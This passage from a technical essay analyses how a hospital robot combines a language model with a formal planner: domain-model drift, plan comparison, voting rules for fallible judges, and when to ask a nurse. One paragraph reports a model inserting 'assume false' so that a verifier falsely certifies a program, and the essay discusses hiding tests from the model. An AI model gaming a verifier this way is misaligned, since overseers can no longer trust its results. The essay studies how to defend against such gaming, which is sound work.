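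The researchers therefore added five checks based on inventory theory, such as whether orders swing too widely from one stage to the next. Roughly one in four repairs that satisfied the solver failed these checks and would otherwise have looked like successes.

### Twenty edits

A small risk per edit adds up. If 5% of accepted edits are unfaithful, meaning that they change the system's objective in a way the hospital would reject, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among 20 edits is

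1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

After 14 edits, the hospital is more likely than not to have at least one unfaithful edit. If a reviewer catches four out of five unfaithful edits, the rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that at least one gets through in 20 edits falls to 18%.

The 5% is an assumption, but it matches the best result in the tests by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, where the highest average precision of any language model was 0.95. About 5% of that model's proposed edits were not among those that would restore the original domain model, though some of these may have been harmless. The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because a language model that misunderstands a term may do so every time. If they aren't independent, the chance of at least one bad edit is lower, but a hospital that has one will probably have several.

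### Comparing the allowed plans

The text of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since deleting one word can open every corridor. A better measure is the set of plans that the edit allows or forbids. Let *M* be the domain model before the edit and *M′* the one after it. For a fixed collection of tasks and a maximum plan length,

newly allowed = Plans(*M′*) \ Plans(*M*),

newly forbidden = Plans(*M*) \ Plans(*M′*).

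Deleting "clear" newly allows deliveries through a corridor that is not clear, whether or not a person is in it. The two-edit repair newly allows them only when no person is there. A nurse who reads "drive into the corridor while a person is standing there" can object without knowing PDDL. She would still have to ask what else "not clear" covers, because the domain model has no word for a hospital bed.

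Listing every plan is often impossible, but a program can summarise them. Planalyst, a tool presented by Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, turns a planning task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond one to one to the plans up to a given length. It can then count the plans, even when there are trillions, and calculate the share that use a particular action:

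share using action *a* = (number of plans that contain *a*) / (number of plans).

The hospital could use plan counting to compare versions of a domain model, although Speck and colleagues did not use it that way. If half of the delivery plans leave insulin on the trolley before an edit and all of them do afterwards, the edit has removed the plans that put it in the refrigerator. The total number of plans alone would be misleading, because an edit might remove 100 safe plans and add 100 dangerous ones. Exact counting is also hard in the worst case. Finding which actions some plans use and others avoid is probably much easier, and may be enough for a first warning.

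*D-VAL* (2021) describes a program that tests whether two domain models are equivalent, that is, whether they can reach the same states whatever objects are present. The program works fully only on simple domain models. When several actions share the same effects, it can sometimes prove equivalence but can never disprove it. It suits edits that shouldn't affect what the model can do, such as tidying up a file. A repair is supposed to change something, so the hospital needs to know which plans have changed.

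A comparison of allowed plans also misses changes in preference. If the new language model always chooses the trolley and the old one always chose the refrigerator, both sets above are empty. The hospital should therefore also run the whole system on the same tasks after every update and record which plans it chooses.

### Few direct measurements

Few experiments measure drift in a language model joined to a formal solver. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) comes closest. It tests four models on 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems in which a user adds constraints over four to ten turns. The system keeps a formal list of the constraints, and a solver checks whether the list is consistent and whether the latest answer obeys it.

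Kawada separates contradiction, where the list of constraints becomes inconsistent, from "satisfiable drift", where the list is consistent but the answer breaks it, such as a schedule that puts Bob on Tuesday after the user has ruled that out. The best method fed the solver's findings back to the model and let it retry up to twice. It was 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, but 98% to 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift. The largest model's accuracy fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

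Any system that compares the answer with the list can detect those errors. Kawada's system returned the last answer even if it still broke a constraint, whereas a hard veto would have withheld it. A failure is harder to detect when the model omits a constraint from the list and then gives an answer that obeys the rest. Under Kawada's definitions, that turn is neither contradiction nor drift, although the answer counts as wrong. The headline figures therefore do not show how often the written constraints changed.

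No experiment described here follows one planning domain through a long series of language-model edits and compares the allowed plans after each edit. The 64% figure is therefore calculated from an assumed rate of 5%, and nobody has yet measured that rate in a working system.

### Keeping the goal and some tests out of reach

The simplest safeguard is to stop the language model from editing the goal. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies this to programs. The model may add code and proof steps but may not alter the contract that defines what the program must do. In one recorded case, the model added the statement "assume false", from which a verifier can prove anything. The verifier reported success, but a separate audit rejected the program and gave it a negative score. The audit feedback also included an instruction to restore a frozen line.

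A hospital can run a similar audit on its planning files by comparing the goal with an approved copy. It should also restrict which actions may add facts mentioned in the goal. Otherwise, the language model can change what "cold" means by changing an action's effects. Neither measure helps in the original dispute B, because the approved goal never mentioned temperature.

The hospital can also hide some constraints from the language model and use them as tests. Helff and colleagues' renamed trains work this way, since a model cannot tailor its answer to names it has not seen. But every rejection reveals a little about the hidden test. If a test catches 90% of bad edits and the language model submits 20 different bad ones, with independent results, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. The hospital would have to limit attempts and write new tests from time to time.

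A third measure is to store every edit as a separate version, with the reason for it and a list of the plans it newly allows or forbids. Engineers can then undo a bad edit, though not effects it has already had, such as a spoiled dose. They should compare each version with the last one a person approved as well as with the one before it. Otherwise, a series of edits that each look trivial can add up to a large change that no single comparison shows.

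### Problems that must stay unsolvable

Must-fail tests cannot cover every route to a dangerous situation, but the hospital can do so by writing the situation as a goal, such as "robot in the corridor and person in the corridor", and giving it to the planner after every edit. The goal must stay unreachable. If the planner finds a plan, that plan shows how the edit made the danger possible. Deleting "clear" would fail this test because the robot could then drive into the occupied corridor.

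The repair method in *Planning Task Shielding* then changes the actions automatically. The paper's example is an approval process in which nobody should be able to approve an application that has been escalated because of concerns about the client. The planner finds a way to do so by submitting the application, escalating it and then approving it directly.

The researchers suggest two possible repairs. Direct approval could require that the client is safe, or the escalation step could stop adding the fact "escalated". Both make the forbidden state unreachable, but the second does so by no longer recording the escalation, and a client who raised concerns could still get direct approval.

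The method's changes only make actions harder to use or leave fewer facts true, and the researchers prove that every plan that works afterwards also worked before. The proof assumes that preconditions only require facts to be present, so having fewer facts can never enable a new action. It does not cover preconditions that require a fact to be absent, such as "no person in the corridor". If an edit made some action delete the fact that a person is there, the robot could drive in.

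The researchers compared several ways of choosing the changes on 90 tasks, with half an hour for each:

- One method finds the fact in the forbidden state that the fewest actions can bring about, and removes it from the effects of those actions. It succeeded on all 90 tasks, but on the artificial ones it made 47.8% more changes than necessary on average.
- Another lists up to 100 plans that reach the forbidden state and computes the smallest set of changes that blocks them all. It succeeded on 49. Listing only ten plans often left other routes open.
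- A third tries changes one at a time and uses the planner's latest plan to decide what to change next. It succeeded on 42 when it searched for the fewest changes, and on 43 in a faster version that did not.

Success here means only that the forbidden state is unreachable. The researchers did not test whether useful plans survive, and some of the changes were absurd. In Blocks World, one kind of repair requires a block to be on top of itself before an action can be taken, so the action can never be taken.

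The method that succeeded on every task would make a similar change in the hospital. If a person were already standing in the corridor, it would remove "robot in the corridor" from the effects of driving there. Both the forbidden state and the ward would then be unreachable in the file, and a robot that did drive into the corridor would have no recorded location. The researchers propose limiting the allowed changes. The hospital would need a certificate of unsolvability for the forbidden state as well as must-work tests. For dispute B, it would first need a term for temperature.

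### Telling correction from drift

One objection to all these safeguards is that the hospital may have needed a change of objective. Its original specification was wrong about both the cup and the trolley, and a system that never moved away from it would keep making the same mistakes. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) gives this objection some support. It assessed 330 optimisation models that language models had written from text, before and after automatic repair. Only nine were faithful to the text before repair. Repair made another 163 faithful, and eight of the original nine remained so.

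Repair clearly did more good than harm there, but almost everything was broken to begin with. With only one damaged model out of nine, the true damage rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly half, which is too uncertain to predict how repair would affect a mostly correct specification. A hospital with a working domain model has more to lose from each edit, so it needs to count corrections and damage separately.

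Whether a change is a correction or drift depends on how it is made. If a manager sees that the robot will now drive past litter but still stop for people, and agrees, the two-edit repair is a correction. If the language model makes the same repair overnight, it is drift, even though the robot behaves well, and nobody would have noticed if the model had chosen the one-edit repair instead. The manager also has to approve the consequences as well as the text, which requires seeing which plans a line of PDDL allows before signing it off.

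The reason for the edit also matters. A camera image of a paper cup is evidence that the old rule was too strict, but the planner's failure to find a plan is not, because it would also fail if a bed blocked the corridor. The hospital could approve some edits in advance, such as corrections to the initial state that cite a recent camera image, and require a person to review any change to a precondition, an effect or the goal.

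A frozen specification can also become wrong, because what the hospital wants can change. If the pharmacy switches to a medicine that tolerates room temperature, a rule that sends every dose to the refrigerator will cause pointless delays.

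## Weighing reliability against the cost of errors

No matter how carefully a hospital maintains its domain model, the formal core and the language model will sometimes disagree, with one approving a plan that the other rejects. The robot then has to carry out the plan or refuse it. One way to choose is to treat both components as fallible. The designer uses their outputs to estimate how likely the plan is to be bad, then compares the harm of carrying out a bad plan with the harm of refusing a good one.

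### When to refuse a plan

Let *H* be the loss from executing a bad plan and *F* the loss from refusing a good one, each compared with making the right decision. For example, if the insulin would spoil on the warm trolley, the ward lacks a usable dose whether or not the robot delivers it, so *H* covers only the wasted insulin and the danger that a nurse injects the spoiled insulin.

If the plan is bad with probability *q*, executing it has an expected loss of *qH*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*F*. Refusing is better when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which rearranges to

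*q* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If executing a bad plan and refusing a good one are equally harmful, the robot should refuse any plan that is more likely to be bad than good. If executing a bad plan is 20 times as harmful, the robot should refuse any plan with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being bad.

### A 95% judge and an 80% judge

Suppose the formal core is right about 95% of plans and the language model about 80%, where being right means correctly predicting whether the plan would work on the ward. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that half of all plans are good. Out of 1,000 plans, the verdicts would fall like this:

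| Formal core | Language model | Good plans | Bad plans | Chance the plan is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 380 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Approves | Objects | 95 | 20 | 17% |
| Rejects | Approves | 20 | 95 | 83% |
| Rejects | Objects | 5 | 380 | 98.7% |

The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that only the formal core is right is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the probability that only the language model is right is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When they disagree, the formal core is therefore right with probability 0.19/0.23, or 83%.

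Although that figure seems to favour giving the formal core final authority, the robot should refuse the 115 plans that the formal core approves and the language model objects to. The objection is wrong for 83% of these plans, but refusing them all wastes 95 good plans at a cost of 475, while executing them all lets through 20 bad ones at a cost of 2,000.

The total losses over the 1,000 plans show how much the rule matters:

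| Rule | Bad plans executed | Good plans refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model decides | 100 | 100 | 10,500 |
| Formal core decides | 25 | 25 | 2,625 |
| Refuse every plan | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Either objection blocks the plan | 5 | 120 | 1,100 |

Letting the formal core decide alone is slightly worse than never using the robot, because 5% of the plans the core approves are bad and using the robot is worthwhile only if fewer than 4.8% are. Under these costs, either component should be able to block a plan.

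### Weighted votes

The mathematics of combining fallible judges goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if judges are independent, equally reliable and right more than half the time, their majority vote becomes more reliable as their number grows. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority vote less reliable.

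Condorcet's voters are all equally good, so his theorem does not settle how to weigh a 95% judge against an 80% one. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush solved that problem for two equally balanced options in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, then allowed for options that are not equally likely to be right and for mistakes with different costs. In the hospital's terms, their rule is to execute the plan when

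Σ *x*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) + ln(*g* / (1 − *g*)) + ln(*F* / *H*) > 0.

Here *p*ᵢ is how often judge *i* is right, *x*ᵢ is +1 if that judge approves and −1 if it objects, and *g* is the share of plans that are good. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The formal core's weight is ln 19 = 2.944, and the language model's is ln 4 = 1.386. If half of all plans are good, the term for *g* is zero, and the costs contribute ln(5/100) = −2.996. If the formal core approves and the language model objects, the total is 2.944 − 1.386 − 2.996 = −1.438, so the robot refuses.

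Nitzan and Paroush also worked out when one expert should decide alone and when the decision-maker should consult nobody. With these two judges and half of all plans good, the best rule depends only on the ratio of the costs:

| *H* / *F* | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Above 76 | Refuse every plan |
| 4.75 to 76 | Execute only if both approve |
| 0.21 to 4.75 | Follow the formal core |
| 0.013 to 0.21 | Execute if either approves |
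| Below 0.013 | Execute every plan |

The boundaries are the quotient and product of the judges' odds of being right, 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, so they fall at 19/4 = 4.75 and 19 × 4 = 76. Following the language model alone is never best at any ratio of costs, because it is the weaker judge on every kind of plan in this example.

Several language models together could outweigh the formal core. In the equal-cost version of the rule, which Berend and Sapir give in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, the odds of each side's supporters are multiplied and the two products are compared. Two language models that are each right 80% of the time have combined odds of 4 × 4 = 16, which is less than the formal core's 19. Three have odds of 64 and would prevail, but only if they err independently, which three copies of one model will not do.

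### When the insulin is late

The costs in the example suit a routine delivery, where a needless refusal means a short wait. Suppose instead that a patient needs the dose soon, so *F* is 50 rather than 5. The threshold rises to 33%. After the language model objects, the chance that the plan is bad is only 17%, so the robot should ignore the objection and follow the formal core.

If the delay endangers the patient and *F* is 600, the threshold is 86%. When the formal core rejects a plan, there is an 83% chance that the plan is bad, which is below the threshold, so the robot should go ahead as long as the language model approves. In dispute A, it would try to drive round the paper cup even though the planner reported that no plan exists.

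That conclusion depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. A loss of 100 might be reasonable for a robot that gets stuck behind a cup, but not for one that hits a patient. If *H* is 1,000 and *F* is 600, the threshold is 37.5%, and the formal core's rejection prevails again. *F* also depends on the alternatives. It is large only if the insulin has no other way to reach the ward, and *F* would fall again if a nurse could fetch the insulin in five minutes.

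Getting another opinion can cause a delay. *System Switch* (2026) studies this in the video game Doom, where a fast learned program makes every decision and calls a slow reasoner only under certain conditions. The game keeps running while the reasoner works. Activity in a hospital corridor also continues during a delay, so the expected benefit of a language model's verdict has to exceed the harm from waiting for it.

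### A critic that objects to half of all plans

In the 95%/80% example, half of all plans are bad, and the language model objects to half of all plans. In a hospital with a well-tested domain model, most plans will be good, so the result will be different if the language model still objects to half of them.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 plans are good. The language model objects to 90 of the 100 bad plans, but also to 410 of the 900 good ones. The formal core still judges 95% of both good and bad plans correctly, so it approves 855 good plans and 5 bad ones. Among these, the language model objects to about 390 good plans and 4.5 bad ones. Only 1.1% of the approved plans it objects to are bad, well below the 4.8% threshold.

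If these objections were binding, the hospital would lose about 1,950 in refused deliveries to avoid an expected loss of 450. The original costs are unchanged, so cheap refusals are not enough to justify a veto for every critic. The objections must also be informative. One objection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by

(share of bad plans it objects to) / (share of good plans it objects to).

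The factor is 0.90/0.456, or about 2, for this critic, compared with 0.80/0.20, or 4, for the language model in the first example. A critic that objects to everything has a factor of 1, so its objections change nothing.

This ratio also works for critics whose accuracy differs between good and bad plans, as GPT-4's did in 2023. Nitzan and Paroush's formula does not fit such critics because it assumes equal accuracy on both.

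### Mistakes that both components make

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the errors are independent, especially if the language model wrote the domain model or takes its preconditions from it. The formal core is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 plans and the language model on 200. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 10.

At the other extreme, the language model could repeat all 50 of the formal core's mistakes and add 150 of its own. The formal core would then be right in every disagreement, so the robot should ignore the language model's objections to any plan the formal core has approved. Agreement would also be weaker evidence that a plan is good. The two would jointly approve 400 good plans and 25 bad ones, so a jointly approved plan would have a 5.9% chance of being bad. That exceeds the threshold under the original error costs, so the robot should not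 go out even when both approve.

Between these extremes, the language model's objection no longer justifies refusing a plan once the model repeats more than about 42 of the formal core's 50 mistakes. If the two never make the same mistake, every plan they both approve is good, and a plan the language model objects to has a 20% chance of being bad. A critic that makes different mistakes is therefore more useful than its accuracy alone suggests. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best voting rule for the special case of totally interdependent judges, but a hospital would seldom know how its components' errors are related.

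Information about what each component can represent, if available, is more useful than average reliability. The 95% figure is an average over all plans. In dispute B, the domain model has no term for temperature, so the validator's approval provides no evidence about heat. If the language model's warnings about heat are right 80% of the time, there is an 80% chance that the plan is bad, compared with the 17% calculated from the averages.

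The opposite holds when the language model objects that the robot has not picked up the insulin. The validator tracks that fact exactly, so if it has approved the plan, the objection is almost certainly wrong. Giving each component a single weight ignores this difference.

### When a fixed order is better

The threshold rule requires accuracy figures that a hospital may not have. If the formal core in the first example were right 99% of the time instead of 95%, the chance that a plan is bad after the language model's objection would fall from 17% to 3.9%, and the robot should execute the plan. A hospital that tests 50 plans and finds one wrong verdict cannot tell whether the core's accuracy is 95% or 99%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 99.9%. The language model's accuracy is likely to be even less certain, since it changes with the prompt and the version.

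A fixed order of authority, in which one component always prevails, needs much less information. If there are two components, half of all plans are good, and accepting a bad plan is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the more reliable component should decide alone, however small its advantage. The hospital then needs to know only which component errs less often. Later work in this tradition, including *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (1998), compares how likely such simple rules are to be best when the judges' skills are only partly known.

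The calculation can be useful even when the costs are rough estimates. For the 95%/80% pair, the hospital only needs to judge that a bad delivery is between 4.75 and 76 times as bad as a needless refusal, because any ratio in that range lets any objection block the plan. If the managers will not put a finite number on a patient's death, *H* has no upper limit, and under the formula the robot should never move. In that case, they would do better to agree on a fixed rule for deliveries that could kill someone.

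Consistency is another reason to fix the order, because nurses who work beside a hospital robot need to predict what it will do. If the hospital updates its error-rate estimates every month, the robot could heed an objection in March and ignore the same objection in April because one estimate has crossed a threshold.

A designer who chooses a fixed order of authority for its simplicity is still assuming something about how harmful each mistake is, even if nobody has calculated it. For the example pair, giving the formal core final authority is right only if neither mistake is more than 4.75 times as harmful as the other.

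### Sending each question to one component

Each component is better at certain questions, so a system can use a program called a router to send each question to the component that handles that kind best.

Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built a router for a cheap single-board computer. The router classifies each question as arithmetic, algebra, logic or a word problem from its sequence of word types, such as numbers, operators and names. Exact solvers answer the first three kinds, and a small language model answers the word problems. Routing happens before the language model runs.

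On 100 test questions, this system scored 78.0%. The same language model scored 58.7% when it chose among the same solvers itself, partly because it often failed to call the logic solver and wrote faulty calls to the algebra solver. Allowing the language model longer answers to word problems raised the router system's score to 98.3%. The router and a set of handwritten rules both classified every question correctly, which Sadhu and colleagues attribute to how clearly the four categories differ.

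A language model can also be the router. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model identifies the type of reasoning a problem needs, and the system uses that type to choose one of four solvers. GPT-4o selected the expected solver for 98.0% of problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 for 99.3% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B for 76.8%.

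Good routing did not guarantee good answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 routed slightly better than GPT-4o, but the system using it answered 73.4% of the problems correctly, compared with 92.1% for the system using GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to worse translations into the solvers' languages. On one set of first-order logic problems, GPT-4o did better when it answered directly after learning the problem type (76.0%) than when it used the solver (69.1%). The router could not choose direct answering because its only options were solvers.

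A system can also split authority within a single question. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) presents Logitext, a notation for marking up written policies. If a policy says to remove posts that are both hateful and an immediate threat, the language model judges "hateful" and "immediate threat" separately, and the solver Z3 checks whether both conditions hold. In the hospital, a language model could similarly judge whether a shelf is cold enough while the validator checks that the robot can reach it.

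Logitext beat ordinary prompting on four of five legal tasks, with 100 examples for each task. On the fifth, it was right 33% of the time, against 72% for ordinary prompting. Oh and colleagues found cases where the language model misjudged a clause but reached the right answer when it read the whole text at once. In other cases, the markup treated a list of examples in the policy as a set of requirements, and the solver enforced them.

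### Who controls the router

A router chooses what will judge each plan, so whoever sets the router's rules holds much of the final authority. This is the person who marks up the policy in Logitext and the language model in the system of Xu and colleagues.

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) describes Plan-SOFAI, a system that uses a few numerical thresholds to choose between a language model and a classical planner. The language model, trained on planning problems, proposes a plan first. A controller then accepts the plan or calls the planner, Fast Downward, based on the language model's confidence and past record and on whether enough time remains. By default, an adjusted confidence of 0.6 is high enough to try the language model's plan, and the controller accepts that plan if it achieves at least half of the goals.

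The confidence score comes from the probabilities of the plan's tokens, and the design does not base the 0.6 cutoff on any estimate of losses. If the score were a true probability that the plan is good, the threshold rule would justify that cutoff when the loss from a bad plan is 1.5 times the loss from an unnecessary call to Fast Downward.

The rule that accepts plans meeting only half the goals is riskier. On 700 Blocks World problems with a limit of one minute each, the best version of Plan-SOFAI solved 671 and Fast Downward alone solved 586, but a plan that met only half the goals could count as solved. Fabiano and colleagues argue that a partial plan can be "more useful than no solution at all", and note that a user can require every goal by changing the setting to 1. If the hospital's goals were "insulin on the ward" and "insulin cold", the default setting would accept the plan that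 uses the warm trolley, because it achieves one of the two.

The successor system in *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) makes that change. It accepts a language model's colouring only if the colouring satisfies every constraint. Otherwise the controller returns the errors to the model, and after five rounds without improvement it calls an exact solver. However, the system labels a problem unsolvable if either component reports that it is. A program checks the language model's solutions but not its reports that a problem is unsolvable, which is reasonable only where rejecting a solvable problem does little harm.

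The balance can also shift while the system runs. In the family of designs that *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) builds on, the slow symbolic solver's answers help improve the fast, learned solver, so the controller calls the symbolic solver less often over time. This saves computation on familiar problems, but a hospital could approve a system in which the symbolic solver makes most decisions and, a year later, have one in which the fast solver makes most of them, even though nobody has changed a rule.

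Routing by type of task would not help with dispute B. "Take the insulin to the ward" looks like an ordinary delivery, so a router would send it to the planner, which would choose the trolley. The hospital would have to route the objections instead, sending those about modelled facts to the validator and all others to the language model. A program could do part of this by checking whether an objection uses terms from the domain model. But "corridor clear" is one of those terms, so the program would send dispute A to the validator, even though the argument about the paper cup is about whether the validator's definition of the term is right.

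## Referring the disagreement to a person

A nurse who looks down the corridor can see at once whether the robot will get past the cup, but neither the language model nor the planner can settle what "corridor clear" ought to mean. Escalation lets the robot ask a person about a plan instead of carrying it out or refusing it. Escalation takes up that person's time and delays the delivery, and it helps only if the system asks about the right plans and the person answers correctly.

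### When a question is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, which could reject a doubtful character instead of guessing. In the hospital's terms, *q* is still the chance that a plan is bad, *H* the loss from executing a bad plan and *F* the loss from refusing a good one. Let *c* be the cost of asking. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask when

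*c* < min(*qH*, (1 − *q*)*F*).

The right-hand side is the expected loss of the better automatic choice. For a routine delivery, *H* was 100 and *F* was 5. If asking a question adds a loss of 2, the robot should ask when *q* is between 2% and 60%.

With the 95% formal core and the 80% language model, a plan that both approve has a 1.3% chance of being bad, so the robot goes ahead. If only the language model rejects the plan, the chance is 17% and the robot asks a person. If only the formal core rejects it, the chance is 83%, and the robot refuses without asking because a needless refusal does so little harm. Over 1,000 plans, the robot asks 115 questions under this policy, and the total loss falls from 1,100 to 855.

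The robot should therefore ask about Dispute A, where the formal core objects, only when a late delivery does more harm. If *F* rises to 50, refusing such a plan has an expected loss of 8.7, and the robot should ask. Asking is never worthwhile if the loss from asking is above *HF*/(*H* + *F*), because the better automatic choice never has an expected loss above that limit. For the routine delivery, the limit is 4.76.

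### When the person can be wrong too

Suppose the person approves a share *e*₁ of the bad plans and refuses a share *e*₂ of the good ones. The expected loss from asking becomes

*c* + *q e*₁*H* + (1 − *q*) *e*₂*F*,

and the robot should ask only if this is less than the loss of the better automatic choice.

When only the language model objects, refusing the plan has an expected loss of 4.13. Asking a nurse who is wrong about 10% of both good and bad plans has an expected loss of 4.15, so asking the nurse is no longer worthwhile. The hospital should measure the nurse's error rate on disputed plans, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

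A nurse who approves everything has an *e*₁ of 1 and an *e*₂ of 0. The loss from asking is then *c* + *qH*, which is always worse than executing the plan without asking, because the same plans run and the questions add *c* to the hospital's loss.

### What should trigger a question

A system can't calculate *q* for every plan, so designers usually choose an event that triggers the question.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
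|---|---|---|
| The planner finds no plan | Dispute A | Dispute B, where the planner finds a plan |
| The language model objects | Dispute B, if the model mentions heat | Anything that both components overlook |
| Someone or something proposes an edit to the domain model | The deletion of "clear" | Gaps that were there from the start |
| The next action is irreversible | A step that nobody can undo | Lasting harm that the domain model does not represent |
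| The language model is uncertain | An ambiguous request | Confident mistakes |

Irreversibility seems to be the safest trigger for referral, but a pharmacist would have to list the irreversible steps because a program that searches the domain model for them will miss some. For example, when the robot puts the insulin down on the trolley, the model treats the step as reversible because the robot can pick the insulin up again. The insulin spoils in the meantime, but the model doesn't include that fact.

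The other triggers can also fire too often, for example when the planner keeps timing out or the language model objects to half of all plans.

### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that turns a language model's uncertainty into an exact trigger. It works like this:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The system labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here".
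2. The model then has to answer which letter is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids the penalty that longer descriptions suffer.
3. Before the robot goes to work, people label the right option in a calibration set of 400 example scenarios. For each example, the system computes 1 minus the score of the right option, which is large when the model gave the right answer a low score.
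4. The system sorts these errors from smallest to largest. With *N* examples and a target success rate of 1 − *ε*, it takes the error at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error *q̂*.
5. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q̂*.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot executes it. Otherwise a person chooses among the remaining options or stops the robot. If E is the right choice, the person supplies the missing action.

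For a target of 85%, the position is 341 out of 400. Suppose the error at that position is 0.90, so an option needs a score of at least 0.10 to remain. If the language model gives the refrigerator shelf 0.55, the trolley 0.30 and every other option less than 0.10, two options remain and the robot asks a person. If it gives the shelf 0.93, only the shelf remains and the robot goes ahead.

Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It works because a new scenario drawn in the same way as the calibration examples is equally likely to take any rank among them. The right option therefore passes the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, because the threshold is based on the model's actual errors.

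That probability is an average over the calibration sets Ren and colleagues might have collected. To get a guarantee for the one they did collect, they make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target holds with 99% confidence. For plans with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score that the right action receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

### What the guarantee leaves out

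The guarantee applies only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a hospital that calibrated its robot on one ward could not rely on it on another. It also assumes that the text given to the language model covers every relevant object, that the robot can perform the chosen action, and that the person answers faithfully.

The success rate is also an average over all tasks. If insulin makes up 10% of deliveries, a robot could mishandle every dose and still succeed on 85% of its tasks.

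In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model knew only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% when the robot never asked for help. KnowNo needed help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. At that rate per step, a robot that made 40 four-step deliveries a day would ask about 93 questions, although the researchers had deliberately made the sorting tasks ambiguous.

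In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only about three-quarters of the tasks, since it could choose the correct action and still drop something. It asked for help in 67% of tasks. Conformal prediction makes up for a worse language model by having the robot ask for help more often. With the older model GPT-3.5, which favoured the later letters whatever they stood for, the plans were right just as often, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of tasks.

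KnowNo also has no formal planner. In dispute A, the language model might give "drive round the cup" a score of 0.97. That would leave one option, so the robot would go ahead without asking, even if the formal core rejected that option. A hospital that uses both components should also have the robot ask a person when the only remaining option fails the validator.

### Asking less often

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, point out that demanding a higher success rate makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more often. They retrain the language model with an extra penalty when the right action is in the set but another action has also passed the threshold. If the right action is missing, the penalty is close to zero, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to exclude the others. Retraining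 changes the scores, so the system has to recalculate the threshold along the way. In simulated grid worlds, the robot asked for help less often than with two other retraining methods.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) changes the scores instead. The model lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then judges how well each action would serve each meaning. If someone asks a robot to insert a block and there are two holes, they could mean the left one or the right one. The paper reports that the robot asks less often while the sets still usually contain the right action. This approach suits dispute B, because "take the insulin to the ward" could mean "store it there" or "bring it for immediate use", and a nurse could easily say which.

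The question can go to a language model instead of a person. *DROM* (2026) uses conformal prediction to sort spoken commands for a robot arm. When exactly one skill fits, a small, fast program chooses it. A language model interprets the other commands, which made up 520 of the 750 in the test. Sorting commands this way saves computing time, but if a planner and a language model disagreed, the same method would leave the decision to one of them.

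### Where designs place the person

LLM-Modulo consults people only before its loop starts, once per domain and once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues object to having a person prompt the model repeatedly, both because of the Clever Hans effect and because complex problems would take too much of the person's time to be feasible.

This takes little human effort if the domain model is good. In dispute A, however, the fault appears long after the expert has finished helping to write the model, and the loop has no step where the robot could ask about the cup.

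A 2026 system for factories asks the user at that point. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, start from a formal description of what each machine can do, which a program turns into constraints for a solver. Users make requests in ordinary language and must confirm the goal before the solver runs. If the solver finds no plan, the repair cycle has four steps:

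1. A language model examines the conflicting constraints and looks for the cause.
2. It proposes a specific change to the description.
3. The user approves or rejects the change.
4. If the user approves, another language-model agent makes the change and the solver runs again.

The user must also confirm any change that follows a report of a breakdown. The designers fixed these approval points in the workflow because, if the agents chose their own next steps, a change might take effect before the user confirmed it.

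The researchers tested the system on 23 cases from a production line in their laboratory. They ran each case five times, except for the ten simple queries. The system fully answered nine of the simple queries and handled all four feasible planning requests. It explained three of the four infeasible requests satisfactorily and found a plan in all five cases that needed a repair. When a user reported "The conveyor is defective", it removed the conveyor from the description and found a plan that used other machines.

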